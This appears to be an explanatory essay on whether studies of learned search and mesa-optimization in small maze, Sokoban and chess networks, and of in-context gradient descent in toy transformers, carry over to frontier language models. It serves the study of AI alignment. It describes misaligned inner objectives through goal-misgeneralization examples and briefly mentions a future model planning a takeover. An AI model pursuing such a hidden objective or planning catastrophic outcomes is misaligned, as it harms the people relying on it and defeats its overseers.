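# Do findings about learned search in small networks carry over to frontier language models?

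## What learned search is and why it is studied in small networks

In learned search, a neural network internally generates several candidate courses of action, evaluates them and picks one, using a procedure it acquired in training. Chess programs have searched for decades, but programmers wrote their search procedures by hand. Learned search develops without anyone specifying it, through gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors.

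Researchers have looked for learned search mostly in toy settings, where they train small networks from scratch on one narrow task with a known solution, such as solving a maze, finding a path through a graph or completing a level of Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). The systems of practical concern are frontier language models, the most capable large models of their time, which developers pretrain on broad text and then train further, usually with reinforcement learning. A conclusion from a toy setting transfers if it is also true of a pretrained language model. Whether it does depends partly on how one defines search and how one would detect it, and neither is fully settled.

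### Three ways to choose a first step

A small maze has eight cells in a square ring, three to a side, around a solid block. The start is the bottom-left corner and the exit is the top-right. One corridor runs right along the bottom and then up to the exit. The other runs up the left side and then right along the top, but a wall just before the exit makes it a dead end. The correct first step is "right", and quite different networks could produce it.

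A network could use a heuristic, a learned rule that maps features of the present situation to an action without evaluating later steps. Here the rule might be "if the exit is to the right and that way is open, go right". The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a heuristic as a domain-specific rule of thumb that works most of the time but not always.

Look-ahead, by contrast, uses a representation of a later step to choose the present one. The exit has only one open side, so a network could trace the corridor back from the exit, cell by cell, to the start, and then take the first step along that route. It would have considered only one route, whereas a network that searches would extend a route in each direction, find that the upper one ends at a wall, and pick the other.

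All of these networks answer "right". If the wall is moved to the right-hand corridor, the heuristic leads into a dead end, while look-ahead and search both answer "up". Removing the wall and putting the exit in the middle of the top side can distinguish look-ahead from search, because one route then takes three steps and the other five. A network that traces a single line back may take the longer route, while one that compares candidates takes the shorter. These tests are not conclusive, because a slightly richer heuristic ("go right unless the wall is on the right") passes the first, and in a world of eight cells a memorised table of answers passes both.

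The boundaries are also blurry in principle. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, in *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, place some of their hypotheses about maze-solving transformers on a continuum between heuristics and search. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* treats a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best one. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that enumerating candidates is only one way to search, and an inefficient one. He defines a search process as anything that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, add that the candidates need not be solutions, since a chess player may search over threats to counter rather than over possible moves.

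Whether dead-end filling counts as search depends on the definition. In the original ring maze, the cell beside the wall has only one open neighbour, so a network could discard it. The next cell then has only one open neighbour and can be discarded too, and repeating this step back to the start leaves only the route. This works on any maze without loops, but it never lays out two routes and compares them. If search means evaluating candidates, dead-end filling is not search. On Wentworth's definition, the answer depends on whether loop-free mazes are a broad enough class of problems.

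### Mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made the distinction important in AI safety. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. When training, itself an optimization process, produces a model that meets this definition, the model is called a mesa-optimizer. The definition depends on internal structure, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it keeps water in a bottle, because only its designer did any searching.

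The worry concerns the inner objective, which no programmer writes down. If every exit in the training mazes is a red door, a network earns the same reward for seeking red things as for seeking the door. A network that seeks red things would look flawless in training, but in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it would plan competently towards the wrong place. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) applies the same reasoning to next-word prediction, the basic training task for language models.

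Hubinger and colleagues also gave a reason to expect search from some kinds of training. Let a task come in *N* instances, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a budget *P* of optimization power, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Spending *f(x)* of that budget yields a model that can itself apply *x* bits of optimization whenever it runs. The remainder goes into ready-made tuning and has to stretch over all *N* instances, so each instance receives a total of

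$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

On this account, training selects the *x* that maximises the sum. As *N* grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not, so training on diverse tasks favours search. Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with questionable assumptions, and *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* disputes their related argument that search is a compact way to encode a complex policy. It argues that a network has a fixed number of serial steps and a fixed memory, and that whatever search uses is unavailable for a better set of heuristics. But it makes an exception for agents in randomized mazes, which offer few regularities for a heuristic to exploit. Since even a sceptic expects search in mazes, they are a good place to look for it but unrepresentative of tasks in general.

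Researchers also disagree about whether search is the right test for danger. Hubinger defended it in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, arguing that once a model selects among many options by some criterion, that criterion has become an objective of sorts. However, according to a footnote in the 2019 paper, search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, points out that the definition leaves out controllers such as thermostats and guided missiles, which steer towards an outcome without trying alternatives. According to *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, even humans, the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, may not qualify, because little of what they do involves explicitly comparing options.

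A follow-up essay, *malign generalization without internal search*, describes a hypothetical lunar lander that has learned fixed thruster rules keyed to red ground, because every landing pad in training was red. It would steer into a red crater. Hubinger replied that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would still need optimization, though he said he was uncertain. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, defines the general failure without mentioning search, as one in which the policy keeps its capabilities in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The critics seem right that the red-door failure can happen without search. Search would add the ability to find new ways to pursue the wrong goal in situations that no learned rule covers.

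### Where a language model could search

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which compute new numbers called activations. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. It produces one token, which the model appends to the text before running again.

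Such a model could search in its activations before it produces any words, which is called latent planning. It could also search in writing by producing a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in tokens before the answer. For the ring maze, it might write that the upper corridor ends at a wall and the lower one reaches the exit before answering "right".

The fixed depth of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, tightly limits search in activations. Each token passes through the same limited number of distinct layers. As NicholasKees and janus explain, information can only move up the stack of layers, which caps the number of sequential steps in a forward pass. The layers also do not share weights, so the network has to learn a subroutine in five places if a search needs it five times in a row. A network that advanced one cell per layer could not trace a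 corridor with more cells than the network has layers, unless it treated whole stretches of corridor as single steps.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares a model's forward pass to a chess grandmaster with one second to move. The grandmaster can do hardly any calculation in that time and relies on intuitions shaped by years of slower calculation. The essay therefore expects the model to be a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like parts. A chain of thought loosens the limit on calculation because each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass.

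Search that a language model writes out is easier to see than search inside its activations, but it need not determine the model's answer. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the trees of moves that language models wrote out while reasoning, and fitted models of how the final move depended on the tree. The language models did not act on the deeper parts of these trees. Search can also be present in activations without being used, and this is harder to detect.

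### Probes and patching

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. For ring mazes with the wall in one corridor or the other, the quantity might be whether the route will pass through the middle cell of the right-hand side. Researchers run the network on many such mazes, record the activations *h* at one layer before the first step, and label each record yes or no. They then fit weights *W* and an offset *b* so that *g(Wh + b)* matches the labels, where *g* turns a score into a prediction. Finally, they test the probe's accuracy on mazes not used in the fitting.

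Even a nearly perfect probe would not show that the network plans its route. In these mazes the route passes through that cell exactly when the wall stands in the other corridor, so the probe may be reading the position of the wall, which is part of the input. Even if the network does record its future route, later layers may not use that record, a possibility that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises for probes in general. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether the model uses the information that the probe has found.

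Models often don't use the information that a probe can decode from their activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into features and removed groups of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output substantially more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe. A failed linear probe also doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a non-linear probe can sometimes recover structure that a linear one misses (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

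Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. Suppose two ring mazes differ only in the wall, so that the correct first step is "right" in maze A and "up" in maze B. Researchers run the network on B and store its activations. They then run it on A, but replace the activation at one layer and one position with the stored one from B before the remaining layers run. If the output changes from "right" to "up", that activation affects the choice. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the difference between the mazes affects the output.

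Probes and patching can give conflicting results in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applied both methods to image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions changed the models' count, even though a probe could barely read the count there. In the final layers, the probe read the count easily, but patching the same positions had little effect.

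Patching can also mislead, because the activation that flips the answer from "right" to "up" might encode the wall rather than a plan. A plan representation is a set of activations that encode later actions and change those actions when altered. To show that they have found one, researchers have to change the encoded route without changing the encoded wall, then check whether the network's steps follow the new route. NicholasKees and janus doubt that this is always possible, since features depend on one another. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an attempt to meet this standard in a Sokoban agent by probing for plans, tracking how they form and then intervening on them. Even a working search mechanism may not determine the output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which learned priors override look-ahead.

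### Four conclusions that a small network might support

Small networks make these tests practical. Researchers know the correct route through each maze, can build pairs of mazes that differ in one wall, and can retrain the network under new conditions with little compute. This is roughly why Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues preferred mazes to pretrained models. Whether a result applies to larger models depends on the specific conclusion.

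The most modest claim is that training can produce search at all, and one convincing case is enough to establish it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes its findings as an existence proof, though for look-ahead rather than search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines of play, which is closer to search. An existence proof shows that gradient descent can find such procedures, but not whether any given language model contains one.

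A much stronger claim is that large models use a particular algorithm, such as dead-end filling. The toy result supplies this hypothesis, but testing it requires evidence from inside the large model. The model would have to compute the same intermediate quantities in the same order, and interventions would have to have the predicted effects. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* suggests that such evidence is unlikely to be found. It predicts that a general-purpose model would use different circuits for chess and for Go, even though one search algorithm can handle both.

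Showing that a training condition favours search requires comparing networks that differ only in that condition, such as the number of distinct mazes in training, and then checking that the trend persists as models and data grow. Studying a single network is not enough, however well it is understood. Such comparisons could test the predictions of Hubinger and colleagues, who expect diverse tasks and the ability to store intermediate results to favour search, and a penalty on computing time to discourage it.

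Lastly, researchers can use small networks to test their measuring methods. They can also build networks that rely on heuristics alone, and count how often a probe detects a plan where none exists. A method that passes might be useful on a frontier model that plans quite differently, but researchers still have to validate it there against something they can check independently. This is because, as NicholasKees and janus point out, a test for candidate plans can in practice detect only those in a format the method can read. If a probe that worked on mazes finds nothing in a language model, the model may not be searching, or it may be storing its candidate plans in some other form.

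## What differs between a puzzle network and a frontier model, and what each side infers

Puzzle networks and frontier language models differ in their data, scale, architecture and training objective, and each difference could make learned search more or less likely. The table below compares four kinds of system. The Sokoban agent is from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) and follows a design from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). The path-finding column combines the mazes of *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* with the generated graphs used to train small transformers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). The chess network is the part of DeepMind's AlphaZero that proposes moves, and AlphaZero normally combines it with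 a hand-written tree search. The last column draws on GPT-3 (2020) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a recent model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| | Sokoban agent | Path-finding transformers | Chess network | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 900,000 generated levels, each a 10×10 grid with 4 boxes | Generated mazes or graphs, in effectively limitless supply | Positions on a 64-square board | Broad text |
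| Scale | 1.29 million parameters | Small GPT-2-style models; 25 position tokens for a 5×5 maze | One pass per move, against tens of thousands of positions with the tree search on | 175 billion parameters (GPT-3) |
| Architecture | 3 layers, run 3 times per move, with memory between moves | Transformer of fixed depth | Residual network of fixed depth | Transformer of fixed depth, with a mixture of experts in DeepSeek-V4 |
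| Objective | Reward: +10 for finishing, +1 per box on a target, −0.1 per step | Predict the next token of the shortest path | Imitate the outcome of a tree search | Predict the next tokens, then usually reinforcement learning |

### How each difference could matter

Varied data should favour search, provided that ready-made rules cannot cover the variety. Guez and colleagues used generated levels because an agent cannot simply memorise which action goes with which picture. Setting the derivative of the formula from Hubinger and colleagues to zero makes the trade-off explicit. With *N* task instances, and *f(x)* as the training cost of *x* bits of search, the best amount of search *x*\* satisfies

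$$f'(x^*) = N$$

If each further bit of search takes more training effort to learn than the last, training should keep adding search until the next bit would take *N* bits of effort, where *N* is the number of instances. With ten instances, an extra bit is worth learning only if it takes less than ten bits of effort, but with 900,000 it would almost always be worth learning.

However, the formula assumes that each instance needs a completely different policy, and the 900,000 Sokoban levels don't fit that assumption, because a rule like "never push a box into a corner that has no target" helps in all of them. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that *N* depends on how one divides up the environment. The same problem affects any comparison with text. Text covers far more situations than Sokoban does, but a model gains little from search when it completes a date or closes a bracket,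 and *Clarifying mesa-optimization* says that the vast majority of tasks need no open-ended optimization. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to help most where the details vary and the high-level features stay the same, as in chess, where a single strategy, guided tree search, works in every position. It isn't obvious that any single strategy works like this for text.

Scale could make learned search more or less likely. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including search. But Hubinger and colleagues also expect training to get as much performance as it can from a small network, and a search procedure can be more compact than the long list of rules it replaces. A small maze network may have to find routes because it has no room to store them. GPT-3 had about 136,000 times as many parameters as the Sokoban agent and could store a great deal. In the discussion under *Gradient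 descent doesn’t select for inner search*, one participant questioned the claim that training favours short programs, asking what the short description of 175 billion parameters would be. Another replied that only relative shortness matters, because simpler behaviours fill more of the space of possible parameters and training is therefore more likely to find one. They did not settle whether this holds for real networks.

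The Sokoban agent reuses three sets of weights to get nine layers' worth of serial computation, and it carries its internal state into the next move. Unlike a transformer of fixed depth, it has to learn a repeated routine only once. Memory should also help, because storing intermediate results gives a search more time to finish. But repetition may matter less than this suggests. Guez and colleagues also tried an agent with nine distinct layers run once per move. It learned more slowly at first but ended up playing about as well. The comparison measured only success at the game, so it doesn't show whether either agent searched.

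*DeepSeek-V4* also differs from a puzzle network in using a mixture of experts. The model sends each token through only a few of its many specialised blocks, called experts, and in the first several layers the token's identity alone determines which ones. A search procedure that served many subjects would have to be in the parts of the network that all tokens pass through, or in experts that many kinds of problem use. Otherwise the model would have to learn the procedure several times.

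The objective matters because it determines the consequences of an early mistake. A Sokoban agent earns its largest reward at the end of a level, and one bad push can make the level unsolvable, so the agent benefits from looking ahead. Next-token prediction scores each token as it comes, but it can also require foresight, depending on the data. The maze transformers learn by next-token prediction, and in a maze without loops a wrong turn at a fork never leads to the exit. The maze team therefore expects to find some representation of later steps. The chess network learns to imitate the conclusions of a search, which it could do either by searching or by accurately predicting what a search would find.

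Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect that training on text leads to search. The people who wrote the text often plan, and a model that can reason about human planning may be able to reuse the same machinery for its own. Current training methods also bring the objectives of language models closer to those of puzzle networks. DeepSeek-V4 has an additional objective, multi-token prediction, which rewards it for holding information about tokens beyond the next one. Reinforcement learning after pretraining brings language models closer still to the Sokoban agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* compares how its Sokoban agent revises plans with how DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, corrects itself in its written reasoning.

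### The case for starting with puzzles

Proponents of transfer point to similarities between the two kinds of model. The maze team's transformer can write a path that jumps through a wall, and early in training it does. It learns to avoid walls only from example paths that avoid them. The team compares this with language models, whose developers don't enforce grammar or human values in training and only show examples of what they want. If both kinds of model learn constraints in the same way, maze experiments might show when a model stops following a constraint it seemed to have learned.

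The team considered three possible results. They thought a model that memorised every maze would be uninteresting, partly because language models clearly do more than memorise. A model that used heuristics without searching might still contain a map of the maze that researchers could study. They saw a model that searched as the best outcome, and expected a mechanistic account of its search to have implications for controlling language models in more powerful systems. *Understanding Search in Transformers*, a page by the project's lead, adds the aim of "re-targeting" the search, which means finding the part of the network that represents the goal and replacing that goal with another while the rest of the search machinery keeps working.

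This is a hope about what would follow from success, and the post gives little argument that a large model's search would resemble a small one's. A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* defended toy models more modestly, accepting that insights might not carry over directly but arguing that researchers who cannot yet explain any planning system should start with a simple one. One of the essay's authors agreed that toy models are better than nothing, but he no longer believed that understanding optimization in them would explain much about optimization in GPT-4.

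The chess study by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues began partly with a report that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model, played chess well enough that it might plausibly need learned search. The researchers instead studied a simpler system, the policy network of the open-source chess program Leela, which turned out to be significantly stronger at chess. This was a sensible choice, but it left open whether the language model uses learned search. The advice to start simple is a reason to study puzzle networks even if none of the findings transfer, so it isn't evidence that they do.

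### The case against

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* expects search in large models to be too messy and diverse for toy results to help much. It suggests that studying how toy networks play chess to learn how future models would plan a takeover could be about as fruitful as studying how babies plan hand movements to learn how adults would plan one. Its main argument is that explicit search would probably be a poor use of the space inside a network. Monte Carlo tree search, the standard search procedure of game programs, repeats the same few operations many times. A network with *n* layers might fit in *n* rounds of it, and would probably play worse than one that used the same layers for good heuristics. Large networks can also pack many computations into the same activations, and the essay expects them to use this capacity for compressed shortcuts.

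A commenter saw a contradiction here, arguing that a network that can do so much at once has room for a copy of a general search routine in every layer, especially if the routine reduces errors across many tasks. The author thought the copies still wouldn't be worth having, but said he was very uncertain. Neither side offered a measurement, and the answer depends on how many tasks would use the routine, which again depends on the data.

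The essay also cites AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, whose network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 with its tree search switched off. The essay mistakenly puts that above the best human players, whose ratings were higher. The rating still shows how strong a single pass can be, but the essay acknowledges that the network might be simulating moves internally. The same doubt applies to the grandmaster with one second to move, because observers see only the move. The claim that no search took place rests on what is known about people. The analogy works better for the origin of the heuristics. A language model learns from text by people who have done slow analysis, and could pick up their conclusions without their method.

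### Whether search is too expensive

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives a more general reason to doubt that trained models search. He argues that search takes more computation than heuristics and that training selects strongly for efficiency. He allows that a model might consider ten plans, or even a million, and choose the best. But a model limited to 10<sup>15</sup> operations cannot consider 10<sup>100</sup> plans, so most of the work must be deciding which plans to consider.

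NicholasKees and janus suggest counting where the bits of optimization in a search come from, and applying this to Shah's numbers supports his argument. Choosing one plan from 10<sup>100</sup> takes about 332 bits. Even at one operation per plan, a budget of 10<sup>15</sup> operations covers only 10<sup>15</sup> plans, which provides about 50 bits. The other 282 have to come from whatever narrowed the options beforehand. Comparing more plans also brings quickly diminishing returns. If the quality of random plans followed a normal distribution and the network could judge it perfectly, the best of ten plans would on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred 2.5, and the best of a million 4.9. A small amount of selection is therefore valuable, but a network that already compares a hundred plans may gain more from better plans than from additional ones.

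All this counts against search by enumeration. A test that rules out half of the remaining options supplies one bit without examining any plan individually, and 332 such tests would be enough. John Wentworth, who favours the broader definition of search, made a similar reply to Shah. He pointed out that someone solving a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit to choose which routes to try. This heuristic works for any start and any exit, and it comes from the general method of dropping a constraint and solving the easier problem. Shah granted that a network might contain a search routine of this kind that calls itself on subproblems, and that his efficiency argument did not clearly apply to it. He still expected models to be tuned closely to their training domains, with search playing a minor part.

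The premise that training selects for efficiency also needs qualifying, because gradient descent does not reward a network for finishing early. The designers fix the number of layers and the operations in each, and training optimizes how the network uses them. Search and heuristics compete for space in those layers, and training can favor search. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* concedes that this can happen for randomized mazes. Hubinger and colleagues expect it wherever most situations are new, because training would have to supply the heuristics in advance.

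It is therefore more efficient for a network to use heuristics in familiar situations and search in unfamiliar ones, as far as its fixed depth allows. This makes findings from puzzle networks harder to carry over to language models, because researchers choose puzzles for their unfamiliar layouts. A language model trained on millions of discussions of a problem may not need to search for an answer, even if it would benefit from search on a problem that nobody has written about.

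### Search in written reasoning

Critics have since called the efficiency argument ironic, because search seems to account for much of the ability of OpenAI's o-series models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. But Shah was discussing a different kind of search, the kind that training might build into a network's inner workings. A model that writes out five approaches and picks one uses many forward passes, each limited to the same fixed amount of computation. Its success shows that search helps when a model can use more computation, but search could still be a poor use of a single pass.

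The reply does count against the broader argument that expense would keep search out of useful AI systems altogether, since developers have been willing to pay for it. The effect of written search on latent planning is less clear. A model that can store intermediate results as text has less need to search in its activations, but reinforcement learning that rewards good written plans could also strengthen the internal machinery for producing and judging them. We can't tell from the o-series which of these happens without evidence from inside the models.

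For safety, search in text may matter as much as search in activations. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* ranks systems by how well they could make long-term plans with catastrophic results. It places a language model that reasons step by step at the lower end of that range, and one that also has a powerful memory in the middle. The essay's doubts about toy models concern the forward pass, so they do not reduce the risk from planning in text.

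### Evidence that would move either side

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* makes predictions about toy settings, so some of the relevant evidence could come from those settings alone. One prediction concerns the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Programmers solve it by recursion, or by dynamic programming, which builds up a table of answers to smaller problems. The essay predicts that a trained network will use neither method and will rely on heuristics instead, as will networks trained on mazes or chess. A commenter predicted the opposite for knapsack problems in which the network has more layers than the largest weight. One author said that finding dynamic programming there would change his view quite a bit.

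Finding a clean search algorithm in a maze network would therefore count against *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, but hardly against *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, which already makes an exception for such mazes. Finding only heuristics in maze networks would be a bigger problem for proponents of transfer, since the task's variety and lack of shortcuts both favour search.

The most direct test in a language model is whether different tasks use the same circuits. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* proposes giving a model matched problems from two domains and looking for where its internal processing diverges. If disabling one component damaged the model's planning in chess, Go and route-finding but left its knowledge of the rules intact, that would be good evidence of a general procedure, and toy networks might then be a reasonable guide to it. Separate circuits for each task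 would support the critics. High scores on planning tasks would not support either side, because good heuristics could also produce them.

*Searching for Searching for Search* doubts that anyone can recognise a whole search process in a network, because any definition wide enough to cover all the variants would be too wide to use. It proposes looking for smaller steps, such as generating an option, eliminating one, scoring one or merging several into one. These are easier to define, and researchers could look for the same steps in a puzzle network and in a language model. The results may still be ambiguous. Taufeeque and colleagues looked in their Sokoban agent for a representation of how good each plan was and could not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search explicitly, but allowed that it might search by some other measure. The essay also warns that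 a search assembled from such steps may have no consistent objective, in which case finding it would not reveal the model's goal.

If a result fails to transfer, none of these tests would show which of the four differences is responsible, because the Sokoban agent and GPT-3 differ in all of them. Saparov and colleagues ask whether language models search poorly for lack of data, for lack of parameters or because of the transformer architecture. Answering that requires comparing models that differ in only one respect. If a search procedure survived each change separately, and then several together, that would be strong evidence for transfer. If adding ordinary text to the mazes in the training data made the procedure disappear, the critics could point to a specific mechanism.

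## A precedent: gradient descent found inside small transformers, then looked for in language models

Researchers have already tried to extend a finding about one learned optimizer, gradient descent, from toy settings to pretrained models. They hoped it would explain in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. For instance, a model that reads a few film reviews labelled positive or negative can often label the next one.

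Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that a transformer learns from examples in its context by running gradient descent during the forward pass. It would fit a small inner model to the examples and then apply it to the new case. They described the result as mesa-optimization, a term from Hubinger and colleagues. Gradient descent improves a single candidate, so it is not learned search in the sense of comparing several. But as with dead-end filling, carrying the finding over to large models requires showing that they use this particular algorithm.

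### One attention layer as one gradient step

A transformer moves information between tokens through its attention layers. Each layer computes a key and a value from each token it can draw on, and a query from the current token. It then adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query, as measured by their inner product. Standard attention passes these inner products through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention uses the inner products directly as weights.

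Suppose a prompt contains *N* examples, each with an input vector *x<sub>i</sub>* and an answer *y<sub>i</sub>*, followed by a new input *x<sub>q</sub>*. Linear regression looks for weights *w* that make *w · x<sub>i</sub>* close to *y<sub>i</sub>*, by reducing the loss

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

The gradient of this loss is the average of *(w · x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>) x<sub>i</sub>* over the examples. If *w* starts at zero, the error on each example is simply *−y<sub>i</sub>*. One step against the gradient, with a learning rate *η* that sets its size, gives

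$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,x_i$$

and the prediction for the new input is

$$w_1\cdot x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

A linear attention layer computes exactly this sum if it uses *x<sub>i</sub>* as the key, *y<sub>i</sub>* as the value and *x<sub>q</sub>* as the query, and scales the result by *η/N*. It doesn't need to compute *w<sub>1</sub>* separately.

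Suppose the hidden rule is *y = 2a + 3b* and the two examples are (1, 0) with answer 2 and (0, 1) with answer 3. For the new input (2, 1), the right answer is 7. Its inner products with the examples are 2 and 1, and multiplying each by that example's answer and adding gives 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7. With a learning rate of 2, the factor *η/N* is 1 and the layer predicts 7. With a learning rate of 1 it would predict 3.5, so training has to find a suitable rate. One step is not always enough. If the second example were (1, 1) with answer 5, the step would produce weights proportional to (7, 5), and no learning rate turns those into (2, 3). The model would need more steps, which it could take in additional layers.

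*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that when a single layer of linear attention is trained on linear regression data, the weights that minimise its training loss implement one step of gradient descent.

### What the trained toy models did

The derivation shows that a layer can perform gradient descent, but not that training makes it do so. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained such layers only on regression prompts. Most of their experiments used ten examples with ten input numbers each, and every prompt had a new hidden rule. Each token contained an input and its answer, so the model did not have to pair them.

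The single trained layer made almost the same predictions as one gradient step. Its weights also matched the hand-built ones after a correction for scale, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. On inputs larger than any in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. This shared failure is much better evidence than equal scores, because two different algorithms could easily agree on familiar inputs but would be less likely to fail in the same way.

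Deeper models beat plain gradient descent, and the researchers could describe them well only with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps. For five layers, this meant tuning ten additional parameters, and a fit is less informative when the fitted algorithm has more adjustable parameters. Models with standard softmax attention matched the construction less closely than those with linear attention. When inputs and answers came in separate tokens, as they would in text, the first layer learned to merge them, but the researchers managed to train that layer only with softmax attention. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, though they hypothesised that language models learn through similar mechanisms.

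Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) followed up with *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. Instead of training on regression prompts, they trained transformers to predict the next vector in a sequence, with a new random rule generating each sequence. The first layer again learned to merge neighbouring tokens. In standard seven-layer transformers, the error fell with sequence length in almost the same way as for seven steps of a hand-built optimizer. The models could also solve regression prompts, which they had never seen in training, but they did less well than they might have because they also paired each answer with the next, unrelated input.

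The evidence from deeper models was less direct. In a six-layer model with linear attention, the team could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head (one of the units that run in parallel within a layer) with 16 and lose almost no performance. But they found the compressed version hard to connect exactly to their theory, so they used linear probes. With these they could decode the next item, and an intermediate quantity that the theory predicts, more accurately at each successive layer. Gradual optimization would produce this pattern, but probes alone cannot establish that it is happening.

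The team also trained models with two and four attention layers on ordinary English text and code. In some, they replaced all but the first attention layer with a "mesa-layer", designed to solve the regression problem exactly in one pass. These models predicted text better than models with linear attention in the same place, and nearly as well as standard transformers. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, this is not enough to claim that mesa-optimization occurs in standard transformers. That seems right, since a built-in optimizer can be useful even if ordinary layers have not learned to imitate it.

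### The test in pretrained models

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that the work on toy models shows only that some transformer weights exist for which in-context learning on a given task is equivalent to gradient descent. They argue that it does not show that ordinary pretraining produces such weights, with the equivalence then holding for any well-defined task.

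The first objection is to the training data. The regression models of 2022 were trained on the same kind of prompt they were later tested on, always a series of input-answer pairs followed by a query. Such prompts make up at most a small part of the text language models train on, and nobody selects that text to teach in-context learning.

Their second objection concerns the hand-built weights. In a model as wide as LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero. The real matrices have far fewer entries close to zero. The factor *η/N* also has to change with the number of examples, and the construction doesn't explain how a model would learn this. Finally, the parameters of the language model GPT-J kept changing from training step 310,000 to step 380,000 while its in-context learning stayed about as good,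 so the ability can't depend on one exact setting of the weights.

The sparsity argument is the weakest of these objections. As von Oswald and colleagues point out, only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, so the separate matrices could be mostly non-zero. The objection about training data is harder to answer. The follow-up's number sequences are closer to language modelling, but each experiment still used a single family of rules that a regression can capture.

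Shen and colleagues also tested how much the order of the examples matters. In the worked example above, swapping the two examples changes nothing, because the layer adds them up. But when LLaMA-7B was shown eight examples from a news classification dataset in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied much more across orders than they did after gradient descent on the same examples. This was true even for versions of gradient descent that process a few examples at a time.

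Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reply that the discrepancy can easily be removed by applying gradient descent to one example at a time, which makes order matter. That answers the objection in principle, but Shen and colleagues had found that the degree of order sensitivity differed even for such methods. Order could also matter because each token in a language model can draw only on the tokens before it, so in a deep stack of layers the early examples get their updates from less data than the later ones. The order test therefore counts against plain gradient descent on the whole set of examples, but does not rule out some of its variants.

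For the main experiment, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight examples from each of four language datasets in the prompt and recorded its answers. They then fine-tuned the model on the same examples, using gradient descent to change its parameters, and tested it without any examples in the prompt. One version changed the whole model. Two others changed only the value matrix of a single layer, in the middle or near the end, because work on toy models suggested that an inner model might be there. If in-context learning were equivalent to one of these procedures, its outputs should match those of that procedure.

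In-context learning and fine-tuning did not agree on any of the three measures: accuracy, how many of the ten most likely next tokens they shared, and how similar the probabilities of the shared tokens were. Reordering the examples in a prompt changed the outputs less than fine-tuning on those examples instead. In-context learning was also usually more accurate. On the news dataset, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%. The gap between the two methods was about the same for models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

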